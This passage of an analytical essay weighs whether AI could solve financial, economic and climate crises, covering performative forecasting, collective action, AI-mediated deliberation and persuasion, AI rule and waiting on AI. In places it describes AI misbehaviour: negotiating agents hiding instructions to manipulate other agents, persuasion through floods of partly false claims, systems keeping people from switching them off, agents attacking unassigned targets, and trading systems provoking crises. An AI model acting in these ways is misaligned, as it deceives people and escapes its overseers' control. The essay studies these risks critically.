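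If the AI publishes its 30 percent forecast, depositors demand $60 million and the bank closes that afternoon. The forecast makes the bank fail sooner, and regulators lose the weeks in which they might have found a buyer. Any figure above 10 percent would cause a run. Publishing 10 percent or less would keep the bank open for now but understate the risk. So the only public forecast that would prove accurate is that the bank is certain to fail, and a more intelligent AI could not produce a better one.

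According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that makes itself true. Here the AI's belief was true, but publishing it still caused the damage.

Deposit insurance solves the problem better than improving the forecast does. If insurance covers $80 million of the deposits and the insured depositors stay calm, the published forecast of 30 percent leads depositors to withdraw only $12 million. The bank can pay them, and the forecast is both public and correct. The AI could instead warn only the regulators, but depositors would then watch the regulators for signs of alarm.

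Milder effects of this kind make it hard to judge a forecaster by its record. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes events whose probability drifts toward the forecast:

new probability = α × forecast + (1 − α) × old probability,

where α now measures the forecast's influence. If α is 0.5 and a forecaster announces a 20 percent chance of an event whose real chance was 4 percent, the chance rises to 12 percent. The forecast was 16 points too high, but it now looks only 8 points too high. A warning can also make a good forecaster look bad, for example when a government cuts taxes in time to prevent the recession it was warned about.

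Some forecasts already affect the outcomes they predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites the American property company Zillow, whose price estimates affect what houses sell for.

### AI in central banks and financial markets

Central banks can use AI for short-term forecasting, the task that the Lucas critique affects least. In 2023, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes tested a machine-learning model on euro area inflation for the European Central Bank. It did about as well as leading conventional models and surveys of professional forecasters, which makes it useful as a check on other forecasts but doesn't show superhuman foresight. Newer language models may do better, but past events are a poor test of them because a model trained on news from 2022 can appear to predict that year's inflation when it is repeating information from its training data.

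Financial regulators also worry about traders' use of AI. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned that widespread use of similar models and data could lead firms to buy or sell at the same time. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the same concern in April 2025, and added that trading systems might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

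Similarity matters because it makes funds more likely to sell at the same time. If ten funds each sell heavily on one day in ten, all ten will sell together on one day in 10 billion if they decide independently, but on one day in ten if they all follow the same model. Each fund sells equally often in both cases, so a regulator who examined them one at a time would see no difference. An AI that could examine all their trades together might spot the pattern. Hayek's objection is weak here because the relevant facts are already in the funds' records.

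### The AI investment boom

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Much of it pays for data centers and their chips. If the four companies halved their spending, builders, chipmakers and other suppliers would lose more than $360 billion in orders a year.

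Heavy investment doesn't prove there is a bubble, since the data centers may earn back what they cost. If they don't, the damage will depend largely on who lent the money. When technology shares collapsed after 2000, the United States had a fairly mild recession. The fall in house prices a few years later did far more harm because banks and households had borrowed heavily against houses. A crash would probably slow AI development too.

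### What is happening to jobs?

Many economists expect AI to destroy some jobs and create others, as earlier technologies did, while many AI researchers expect AGI to replace most mental work and cause mass unemployment. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) find a similar split over economic growth. They say the main reason is that most economists don't assume AGI will arrive. The lowest growth estimates are based only on models such as GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

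Employment data don't yet show clearly whether AI is displacing workers. In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on the earnings or hours of 25,000 Danish workers. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement of workers in the United States, but they found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

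These results can all be true. The Danish study covers an earlier period with weaker tools, and an average across people who already have jobs can miss young people whom companies never hired. The gap for young Americans may also have other causes, such as technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic.

The speed of job losses matters as much as their number. If companies hire fewer beginners each year, governments have time to change taxes and training. If they dismiss millions of people within a few months, those people will cut their spending, and a recession could follow even though the technology works.

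### Ignorance and conflicting interests

AI is most likely to help where instability comes from ignorance. One test is whether the problem would remain if everyone knew the facts. A regulator who learned that ten funds relied on the same model could act before they all sold. A bank run is harder to classify, because depositors may know that the bank is sound and still withdraw their money because they fear that others will. A forecast cannot guarantee their deposits, so they need insurance.

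Bubbles can continue even when investors see the danger. In July 2007, Citigroup's chief executive Charles Prince told the *Financial Times* that as long as the music was playing, "you've got to get up and dance." A fund manager who sells two years before a bubble bursts may be right about the danger and still lose most of her clients to managers who stayed in.

Job loss often involves a conflict of interest. An employer who replaces ten workers with cheaper software gains at their expense, and both sides know it. O'Neill and colleagues blame the economic system in which companies develop AI, and suggest wealth taxes and a basic income if AI replaces workers on a large scale. Some people would have to pay for these policies, and a better forecast would not make them agree to do so.

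An AI like the one in the tax experiments can't resolve such a conflict either, because someone has to give it a goal. Suppose one tax plan produces a productivity score of 100 and an equality score of 0.5, while another produces 80 and 0.65. Multiplying the scores, as Zheng and colleagues did in one of their measures, gives 50 and 52, so the second plan ranks higher. With slightly less weight on equality, the first would rank higher. A government would have to choose the weights before using the AI, and the people who stood to lose would have good reason to fight that choice.

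## If AI found the answers, would societies act on them?

Like a new tax plan, closing a coal mine or building a power line leaves some people worse off, and they will resist. Several critics therefore reject the rescue claim's premise that societies mainly lack answers. On climate change above all, they argue, people have known for years most of what they need to do, but interests, institutions and a lack of will have kept them from doing it.

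### The argument that the answers already exist

Days after Altman published his promise about the climate, Temple (2024) replied in *MIT Technology Review*, using American electricity as his main evidence. Nuclear plants, solar farms, wind turbines and batteries could already clean up the power sector, he wrote, yet fossil fuels still generated 60 percent of the country's power. Even if AI made fusion work, technology would be "necessary but far from sufficient." Owners don't willingly write off plants that still run, and every new wind farm or stricter law costs someone money or threatens a place people care about.

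Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, makes the same point with an imaginary conversation in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* (Project Syndicate, 2026). In the conversation, people have spent $15 trillion by 2035 to build an all-knowing Oracle, and they ask it how to live longer and more prosperous lives. It tells them to decarbonize at once, at a cost of more than $6 trillion a year, and adds that it is only repeating their own research. Friedman concludes that climate change is "a willpower problem" that technology companies have mistaken for a lack of information.

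The dialogue is vivid, but Friedman wrote both parts, so it can't tell us what a superintelligence would say. An Oracle that knew how to make emission-free cement for the price of ordinary cement would have something new to offer. His comparison of countries is better evidence. Singapore has a carbon tax, China has built the world's largest network of ultra-high-voltage power lines, and Uruguay runs its grid almost entirely on renewables. The United States had access to the same research, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it did less. (Will is not the whole explanation either, since Uruguay is a small country with large rivers.)

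O'Neill and colleagues argue that "the issue isn't knowledge, it's action." They blame misinformation, economic structures and vested interests that put profit before sustainability. But they also say that renewables are already cheaper than fossil fuels. If so, the pursuit of profit should favor clean power, at least for new power stations, which slightly weakens their argument.

The objection is strongest for electricity and weaker for problems that still lack a technical solution. Temple accepts that nobody has a clean and affordable way to fly planes or fertilize crops, and political will can't produce an HIV vaccine that scientists don't know how to make. "Willpower" is also a poor name for the obstacle, because countries can all want the same result and still not act.

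### Ten countries and a shared benefit

In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all acted, but each gains more by leaving the effort to others. As an invented example, suppose ten countries can each make one unit of effort against a shared threat. A country that makes its unit loses 3, and every country, including that one, gains 1.

Each unit therefore yields 10 in total for a cost of 3. But a country that acts alone pays 3 and gets back 1, so it loses 2. If the other nine all act, it gains 9 by doing nothing and only 7 by joining them. Whatever the others do, it is better off by 2 if it stays out, so no country acts and each misses out on a gain of 7. An AI that explained this to the ten governments would not change their decisions, because each is already doing what is best for its own country.

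A cheaper technology can change the outcome:

| Cost of a unit | Gain to a country that acts alone | Gain to each country if all ten act | Smallest group that gains by acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 7 | 4 countries |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 8.5 | 2 countries |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 1 country |

Once the cost falls below 1, each country acts for its own sake and needs no treaty. Halving the cost from 3 to 1.5 still leaves a treaty necessary, but makes it easier to agree on. Two countries can now gain by acting together where it used to take four, and a member that cheats saves 0.5 instead of 2. So invention removes the political problem only when it brings the cost below the benefit to whoever pays it.

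The example treats each country as a single person, which hides conflicts within it. At a cost of 0.8 the country as a whole gains 0.2, but a mining region might lose 0.5 while everyone else gains 0.7. If the region can block the law, the country doesn't act. The others could pay the region 0.6, leaving both sides 0.1 better off. This works only if the miners believe the payments will continue after the mine closes.

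### What happened when solar power became cheap

Solar power is the best real-world test of this reasoning and an example of the last row of the table. Electricity from a new large solar farm cost about 90 percent less in 2023 than in 2010. In many sunny countries it is now the cheapest new source, so even buyers who don't care about the climate have a reason to choose it. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024 without a treaty requiring it, largely because households and factories wanted cheaper and more reliable power than the grid gave them.

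But governments had paid for much of the fall in price. From 2000 Germany guaranteed solar producers a high price for their electricity, and German consumers covered the cost through their bills while panels were still expensive. That demand helped manufacturers, most of them eventually Chinese and many with state support, build larger factories and learn to make panels cheaply. In the example's terms, Germany made units at a cost of 3 and the whole world benefited. Invention removed a political problem here partly because some countries had first acted against their narrow interest. An AI that designed a cheap panel from the start might have saved some of that expense, but not the part that went towards gaining experience in running factories.

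Cheap panels also didn't remove other obstacles, such as paid-off gas plants and neighbors who don't want a power line. Temple grants that better alternatives make hard choices "more politically palatable," which fits the middle row of the table.

Solar panels produce something people want to buy, but many climate technologies don't, and removing carbon dioxide from the air is mostly one of these. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide and that one country suffers 2 percent of it. Removing a tonne is then worth $4 to that country, but even the physical minimum of about 120 kilowatt-hours would cost $6 at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The world would gain $194, but the country would lose $2 by acting alone. A better machine couldn't fix this, although electricity below about 3.3 cents would. Acting alone could be worthwhile for a larger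 country, or one that suffers more of the damage.

### Solar geoengineering, where the cheap technology is the problem

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by releasing particles from aircraft in the upper atmosphere. The basic effect is known from volcanoes such as Mount Pinatubo, whose 1991 eruption cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a program of flights would cost an average of a little over $2 billion a year in its first fifteen years, which dozens of governments could afford.

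Here the danger is that someone does too much. If three countries want 0, 0.5 and 1 degree of cooling, and each can pay for all of it, the third will keep spraying until the planet has cooled by a full degree. The other two will get more cooling than they wanted, and they can't opt out because all three share an atmosphere. Economists call this the free-driver problem, since the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone.

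The agreement behind such a program would also have to last. Particles don't remove carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep getting more acidic. If a war or a change of government stopped the flights after several decades, the warming they had prevented would return within years. Rainfall might also shift, and a country that suffered a drought would probably blame the program whether or not it was the cause.

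AI could help design better particles and predict their effects on each region. Better predictions could make agreement easier or harder. As long as nobody knows which regions would lose rain, every government may accept a rule that compensates the losers, because it could be one of them. Once an AI has predicted who the losers are, they have reason to refuse, and the winners have less reason to pay. But a trusted prediction would also help settle how much compensation each loser should get.

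Governments and researchers have struggled to agree on even small steps in solar geoengineering. In 2021 a Harvard team called off a balloon flight in northern Sweden after the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people there, objected. The flight would have tested only the equipment and released no particles. At the United Nations Environment Assembly in 2024, countries failed to agree on a resolution about the technology, although an early proposal would only have set up a group of experts to study it.

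### When people disagree about what the problem is

The countries in the geoengineering example disagree about the goal itself. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, thought such disagreement was normal in public policy. Their 1973 paper, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, contrasts "tame" problems with "wicked" ones. A chess player who must force checkmate in five moves has a tame problem, because the task is clear and she can tell whether she has succeeded. A wicked problem has no agreed definition and no point at which it is finished.

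Planners can't define a problem like poverty first and solve it afterward. Poverty partly means low income, but low income may result from a weak economy, poor schooling, bad health or something else. Anyone who settles on schooling as the cause has already chosen better schools as the solution. Planners stop working on such problems when they run out of time, money or patience. They also can't experiment freely. For example, a city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then easily remove it.

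Just as someone had to choose the weights in the tax experiments, someone has to decide what to measure before a computer can search for the best plan. Rittel and Webber consider that decision the wicked part. Rehak (2024), in *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence*, adds that people must agree whether city traffic should favor cars or bicycles before AI can optimize it, so expecting AI to supply that agreement is circular.

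This is right about goals, but people often disagree about facts too. If drivers oppose a bus lane because they wrongly expect it to double their journey time, a trusted forecast could end the dispute. People can also support the same measure without agreeing on the problem. Two neighbors might both buy solar panels, one to protect the climate and the other to avoid power cuts.

Rittel and Webber count nearly every public policy issue as wicked, including adjusting a tax rate, which governments do all the time. They say societies never solve such problems and only "re-solve" them, over and over. Societies can therefore act on a problem, sometimes very effectively, even when its definition is disputed. Such disputes are harder to reconcile with Altman's idea of "fixing" something once.

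### Can AI help people find common ground?

If agreement is scarce, AI might help to produce it. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in Britain.

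Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in an election and gave the group the top statements to rank for themselves. Members then criticized the winner, and the system wrote new versions in response.

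To compare the system with people, the researchers had one member of each of 75 groups write a statement, with training and the promise of a bonus. The groups preferred the system's statement 56 percent of the time. Members' views also moved closer together after the process, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

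A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and the comparison was with ordinary participants rather than professional mediators. More importantly, people can endorse a statement without giving anything up. Five people can agree on a paragraph about fuel taxes without paying any, and the ten governments in the earlier example could all sign a statement that everyone should act without acting themselves. The Habermas Machine seems most useful where people underestimate how much they already agree, or where bad wording puts them off a proposal.

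AI mediation could also save a lot of time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients, doctors and other citizens in the United States worked out fairer rules for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years. The paper also mentions two weaknesses of the AI mediator. After receiving criticisms, it gave minority views more than their proportional weight, and people can't easily see how it arrives at a statement, which may undermine the legitimacy of the group's decision.

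*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people are supposed to reach their own conclusions by exchanging reasons. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were skeptical of AI. If the skeptics stay away, the others may quickly reach a consensus that a large part of the public rejects.

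### AI agents that bargain for people

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back for the next round, so the attention they can spare limits how many can take part. *Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with one another in well over 100,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better overall, while domineering ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants had their agents hide instructions in messages to manipulate the other side's agent, which would be alarming in a climate negotiation.

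Fast bargaining could help governments find trades that human diplomats miss. One country might accept a carbon price in return for easier access to another's market, and a third might join if the first two shared a battery patent. With ten countries and dozens of issues, people could not examine all the combinations. But in the collective action example, all ten countries can already see the best deal and lack a way to enforce it. AI could make cheating harder to conceal by spotting hidden emissions in satellite data. The other countries would still have to punish the cheat, and each would prefer to leave that to the rest because punishing another country also harms its own interests.

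### Persuasion is easier than informed consent

An AI might also persuade people to support a policy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June 2026, suggests that it would be good at this. In the study, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human who argued for it.

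The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching with the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

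AI also persuaded people to give more money to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about another topic, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and a persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

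Persuading people is therefore no substitute for getting their consent. In medicine, a patient gives informed consent when she understands the treatment, its risks and the alternatives, and is free to refuse. A surgeon who got her to sign by rapidly making many claims, some of them false, would have her agreement but not her informed consent. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much people's views changed, which is a fair measure of persuasion but little evidence of how well they understood the choice.

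The same abilities could help voters give informed consent. An AI can patiently answer every question a voter has about a carbon tax, at any hour, and some of the models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders did. To test whether an AI had informed people or only persuaded them, researchers could show them the best opposing case and a list of the errors in what they had heard, then ask for their views again. Support that disappeared after this would be a poor basis for a policy.

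The AI's persuasive effect may not last. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A climate policy needs support for decades, so a government would have to keep persuading voters, and a coal company could use the same technology against it. But a referendum needs a majority for only one day, and whoever controlled the most persuasive AI could time its use. Reaching voters might be harder than persuading them. The participants had agreed to take part in a survey, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which few people would willingly give to a political campaign.

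### Giving AI the authority to act

If people can't agree, and persuasion doesn't count as agreement, the remaining option is to let an AI decide. There is a reasonable case for this. A ruler who could compel all ten countries to act would leave each one 7 better off, so they might all rationally want such a ruler. Democracies already give limited powers to unelected experts, such as central bankers, because elected politicians are tempted to put off unpopular decisions.

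An AI would still need goals. A parliament that told it to reach zero emissions at the lowest cost might find that the cheapest plan closed every factory in the poorest region first. Adding a rule to protect poor regions would reopen the dispute that the AI was supposed to end. Rittel and Webber said that handing such decisions to human experts "only begs the question," because the answers depend on values and no expert can show that they are true. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this difficulty and may add another, since a very capable system could find ways to satisfy the wording of its instructions but not their intent, which nobody had thought to forbid.

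People would therefore need to be able to correct the AI. But a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. Developers may find a way to build systems that accept correction, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents were already attacking targets that nobody had given them. Even an AI that always accepted correction could become impossible to replace if it ran the power grid and no one remembered how to run the grid without it. Rittel and Webber described a smaller version of this problem in 1973, when they warned that computerizing an office could make the organization harder to change.

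The power to correct an AI ruler also conflicts with the reason for having one. If any one of the ten countries can switch the AI off or leave its control, each can escape its share of the burden, and the collective action problem returns. If switching it off takes all ten, a single country that benefits can keep the other nine under a system that harms them. A rule in between, such as seven votes out of ten, lets a majority shift the burden onto the other three. Federations manage the same problem with courts, constitutions and a good deal of trust, which an AI could not create through intelligence alone.

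O'Neill and colleagues prefer "tool AI," which people use for specific problems, to agents that decide on people's behalf. They imagine AGI drawing up policy options for citizens to debate and vote on directly. Leaving the decision to people avoids most of the dangers of AI rule. But by their own account people already have good options and don't act on them, so a better list would not be enough. They rely on a reformed economy, with limits on wealth and resource use, to weaken the interests that now block action. Winning support for that reform would be at least as hard as winning support for a carbon tax.

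The remaining difficulty is legitimacy. A government can claim a right to rule because citizens chose it and can remove it, or because it produces good results. An AI might produce good results, but people who lose from its decisions would want to know why they should accept them, and superior intelligence has rarely been a good enough reason for the losing side in politics. A vote to install the AI would help, provided the AI had not campaigned for itself using the persuasive skills that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Countries that can't agree on a carbon price would also have to agree on a ruler with the power to set one, which would require more trust than a carbon-price treaty. If they couldn't agree, someone would have to impose the AI by force.

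Authority could also pass to AI without any such decision. *On visions of a good future for humanity* considers the possibility that people would at first stay free to decide less important matters and then gradually lose that freedom. Something similar could happen in a ministry where officials approve an AI's recommendations because they are usually good and checking them takes time. A legislature could watch for this by counting how often officials reject the advice, and by having them work without the system for a week each year.

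## Is it reasonable to wait for AI to solve a crisis?

If societies won't act on what they already know, betting on AI can look like the realistic choice. Eric Schmidt made this argument in autumn 2024 at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that he cofounded, chairs and mostly funds, according to Fortune (2025). An interviewer asked whether the world could meet AI's energy needs and still keep up with its climate goals. ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’* reports that Schmidt thought the world would miss those goals regardless because "we're not organized to do it." He admitted that AI's energy needs would be a problem, but said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it and having the problem."

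### What Schmidt's bet assumes

Invezz's *Former Google CEO prioritises AI investments over climate goals* (2024) presented the remark as advice to put AI investment first. His own words are narrower. He objected to limits on AI and did not tell anyone to stop building wind farms. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, calls it a brief aside and points out that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies. Spelled out, the argument seems to be:

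1. The world will miss its climate goals whether or not it limits AI.
2. Limiting AI would lower the chance that AI solves the problem.
3. Losing that chance would do more harm than AI's extra emissions.
4. So governments should not limit AI.

Schmidt didn't state the third premise, but it has some merit. According to ITPro, Morgan Stanley predicted that data centers would emit 2.5 billion tons of carbon through 2030, about three times as much as without generative AI. If those are tons of carbon dioxide, the extra emissions from generative AI roughly equal what the world now emits in two weeks and would warm the planet by about a thousandth of a degree. Even a small improvement in AI's chance of helping could outweigh that, although the figure leaves out later growth in data centers and any growth AI brings to the rest of the economy.

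Schmidt's first premise is true of some goals, but it falls well short of justifying his bet on AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds some warming, so a world that misses a target by 0.1°C is much better off than one that misses it by a full degree. His reason for the premise also weakens the bet, because if people aren't organized to build the clean power stations they already know how to build, they may not be organized to build the ones an AI designs.

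Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI* restates Schmidt's argument as a choice between missing climate targets without AI and missing them by more with it. But a government can also let companies build AI and tax their emissions, so Schmidt's argument against limiting AI doesn't justify postponing mitigation.

### The chance of a rescue

Anyone who wants to postpone mitigation has to estimate how likely AI is to make up for the delay. For that to happen, four steps must succeed. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

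- AI arrives in time, and no war or collapse stops its development first: 0.6.
- It does what people intend: 0.7.
- It finds a solution: 0.5.
- People carry the solution out: 0.6.

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.126, or about one chance in eight. If the AI were so intelligent that it was certain to find a solution, the result would rise only to about one in four.

Now suppose that acting today means losing 2 units but prevents a loss of 10. Waiting leads to no loss if AI solves the crisis and a loss of 10 if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance that AI solves it, the average loss from waiting is 10 × (1 − *p*), which is below 2 only when *p* is above 0.8. When *p* is 0.126, the average loss from waiting is 8.74, more than four times the loss from acting.

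Calculations like this can mislead, because almost anything looks unlikely once you split it into enough steps. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him even odds at each and arrived at about 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. People forget that a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than they thought, so his odds at the fourth should be better. Likewise, an AI that arrived early and behaved well might be unusually good at finding solutions.

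Raising the last three chances to 0.8 to allow for this brings the total to 0.31, still far below 0.8. A product of chances can never exceed the smallest of them, so in this example, anyone who thinks AI has more than a one in five chance of arriving too late should reject waiting, however much they expect of AI once it exists.

### What if early action does less, or becomes cheaper?

Early action rarely prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a share *f*, and AI could still deal with the rest, waiting pays when

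*p* > 1 − 2/(10 × *f*).

| Share of the loss that early action prevents | Waiting pays if the chance of rescue exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0 |

With a one-in-eight chance of rescue, acting is worth its cost if it prevents at least 23 percent of the loss. Below that, the money is better spent elsewhere. This is an argument against expensive policies that achieve little, but those policies would be poor choices even if nobody expected help from AI.

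Acting might also take money or attention away from AI. If it halves the chance of rescue, from 0.126 to 0.063, and prevents half the loss, the average cost is 6.7 (2 for acting plus 4.7 in remaining losses), which is still below the 8.74 for waiting.

A better reason to wait is that action may become cheaper. Suppose that in ten years the same measures will cost 0.5 instead of 2, and that people will know by then whether AI has solved the problem. If it hasn't, and 3 units of the loss have become unavoidable, the total cost is 3.5. AI has a one in eight chance of preventing all of this, so waiting costs 3.1 on average, and acting now for 2 is still better. If only 1 unit has become unavoidable, waiting costs 1.3 on average, so waiting is better.

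The answer therefore depends on how quickly harm builds up, and with carbon dioxide it builds up quickly, as the Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *Artificial Intelligence Won’t Solve Climate Change*. If emissions fall in a straight line from 40 billion tonnes a year to zero over twenty years, they total 400 billion tonnes. If they stay at 40 billion tonnes a year while everyone waits for AI, they reach the same total in ten years. An AI that arrived then would have to stop all emissions immediately to do as well as the steady decline.

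Costs also don't always fall by themselves. If Germany had also waited for cheap solar panels, they would have taken longer to arrive.

### Irreversible harm and the value of keeping options open

Some damage is permanent, however capable the AI, but the example assumes that a successful rescue undoes all of it. The AI could not bring back people who died in heat waves, and it would struggle to restore a species that vanished before anyone studied it. Warming could also make the West Antarctic ice sheet retreat for centuries, even if the air later cools.

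In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that irreversible harm deserves extra weight when people expect to learn more later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clearing a forest would earn its owner 7 today. Keeping it is equally likely to be worth 12 or nothing, and scientists will know which in ten years. If she had to make a permanent choice now, she would clear it, because keeping it is worth 6 on average. But she can't undo clearing the forest, and if she waits, she can still clear it should it prove worthless and earn, say, 6. Waiting therefore gives her an equal chance of 12 or 6, an average of 9, which is more than the 7 she would earn by clearing now.

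Applied to waiting for AI, this reasoning mostly favors early mitigation, since it leaves people with more choices if AI falls short. Money spent on a power station is also hard to recover, so a government has some reason to wait if it expects much better technology soon. But investing too early is the smaller mistake. A solar farm built in 2027 and made obsolete by fusion in 2037 will still have produced ten years of electricity, whereas a coal plant built in 2027 will have left ten years of carbon dioxide in the air.

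### Have promised technologies delayed action before?

The decision example assumes that the cost of acting is fixed and that decision makers weigh their options patiently. Politicians under pressure may instead use a promised technology as a reason to do less. *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020) traces this pattern through three decades of climate policy.

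They divide the period into five phases, each with its own kind of target and promises. Around the 1992 Rio summit, governments spoke of stabilizing greenhouse gases and looked to nuclear power, efficiency and forests. Britain's nuclear revival produced one more plant. After the 1997 Kyoto summit, attention moved to percentage cuts in emissions and to carbon capture and storage (CCS), which traps carbon dioxide at a power station and buries it. Very little CCS was built, but companies could still build new fossil fuel plants by calling them "CCS-ready."

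The next promise was that burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide would remove it from the air. This became more important as targets shifted to concentrations of carbon dioxide and then to carbon budgets. Since the 2015 Paris agreement, governments have set temperature targets, and the models that guide them rely even more on removing carbon dioxide later.

Part of the mechanism is technical, because the models calculate the cheapest way to meet a target and discount future costs, counting a dollar spent later as less than a dollar spent now. At an illustrative rate of 5 percent a year, removing a tonne in thirty years for $300 counts as only $69 today. A model will therefore select it over a cut that costs $100 now, even though nobody has built the machines. As emissions continue, the promised technology that was supposed to save money becomes necessary to meet the target.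 McLaren and Markusson stress that scientists can make such promises in good faith and still cause delay.

The history shows convincingly how removal technologies entered the models, but it leaves more doubt about how much delay they caused, because governments that disliked costly policies might have found another excuse. Solar power was also promised, and it did arrive. People also don't always do less to cut emissions when they hear of a technical fix. In an experiment published in 2016, Christine Merk and colleagues told some Germans about cooling the planet with particles, and those people spent more of their own money on offsetting emissions than people who had not heard of it.

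*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) sorts arguments for delaying climate action into twelve types. The researchers drew up a list from their own expertise, then refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media from four countries. Two of the types resemble what Schmidt said. "Technological optimism" is the claim that progress will soon bring emissions down, and "change is impossible" is the claim that societies can't organize a large transformation. Lamb and colleagues note that the second often supports the first, since people who have given up on politics turn to technology.

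Recognizing an argument as a common excuse doesn't refute it. Lamb and colleagues grant that these arguments often contain partial truths. In *Intent in climate delay discourses*, Lamb and Mattila (2025) look for ways to separate deliberate delay from citizens' legitimate concerns. Supporters of climate action can cause delay too. In *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, Stern (2020) gives the example of campaigners who insist on transforming society and dismiss smaller steps.

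Several writers have extended the argument to computing and AI. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists "digital solutionism" as one way AI can increase environmental harm, with faith in digital fixes drawing money and attention from other measures. Its framework is based on a literature review and illustrated with six interviews. *The belief in Moore's Law is undermining ICT climate action* (2024) traces similar optimism to decades of steadily improving chips and argues that this optimism "actively impedes" climate action. Joshi accuses technology companies of "writing themselves a blank cheque to pollute."

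This work describes a plausible way that expecting AI to solve climate change could delay action, but it doesn't measure whether that has happened. Firmer evidence would be a climate program that a government cut or postponed because it expected AI to make the program unnecessary. Hopes for AI may also cause delay differently from hopes for carbon removal, which spread partly because carbon removal was easy to put into a model. Superintelligence has no price per tonne and no start date to model, so the expectation that it will solve the problem is more likely to influence speeches and investment decisions than official scenarios.

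### The case for ranking AI above climate work

A more careful argument for changing priorities is that the dangers of AGI could come before the worst effects of climate change. Some forecasts suggest AGI may arrive within a decade or so, while many of those effects will take decades or centuries to develop. On this view, making sure that AI is safe comes first, because an AI that escaped human control could end every other project, including mitigation, and one that worked as intended might make mitigation much cheaper.

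An extra dollar may do more good in AI safety research than in climate projects, even if climate change is the bigger problem overall, because AI safety research gets a tiny fraction of the money. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance in 2023, so another $1 billion would add about 0.05 percent. The same billion could pay for AI safety work that nobody is doing.

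This is a reasonable argument for a donor or a young researcher choosing a field. It assumes that AI safety work can use the money and reduce the danger, which is hard to verify, and it is weaker if AGI takes fifty years. It also doesn't support Schmidt's bet, because someone who fears that AI will escape control may well want to limit it and would be unlikely to treat it as the backup plan for the climate.

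A person who expects a turbulent decade might change which climate projects to support. Cleaner air and public cooling centers help within a few years, while some other measures bring most of their benefits after 2050.

### What delaying AI could cost

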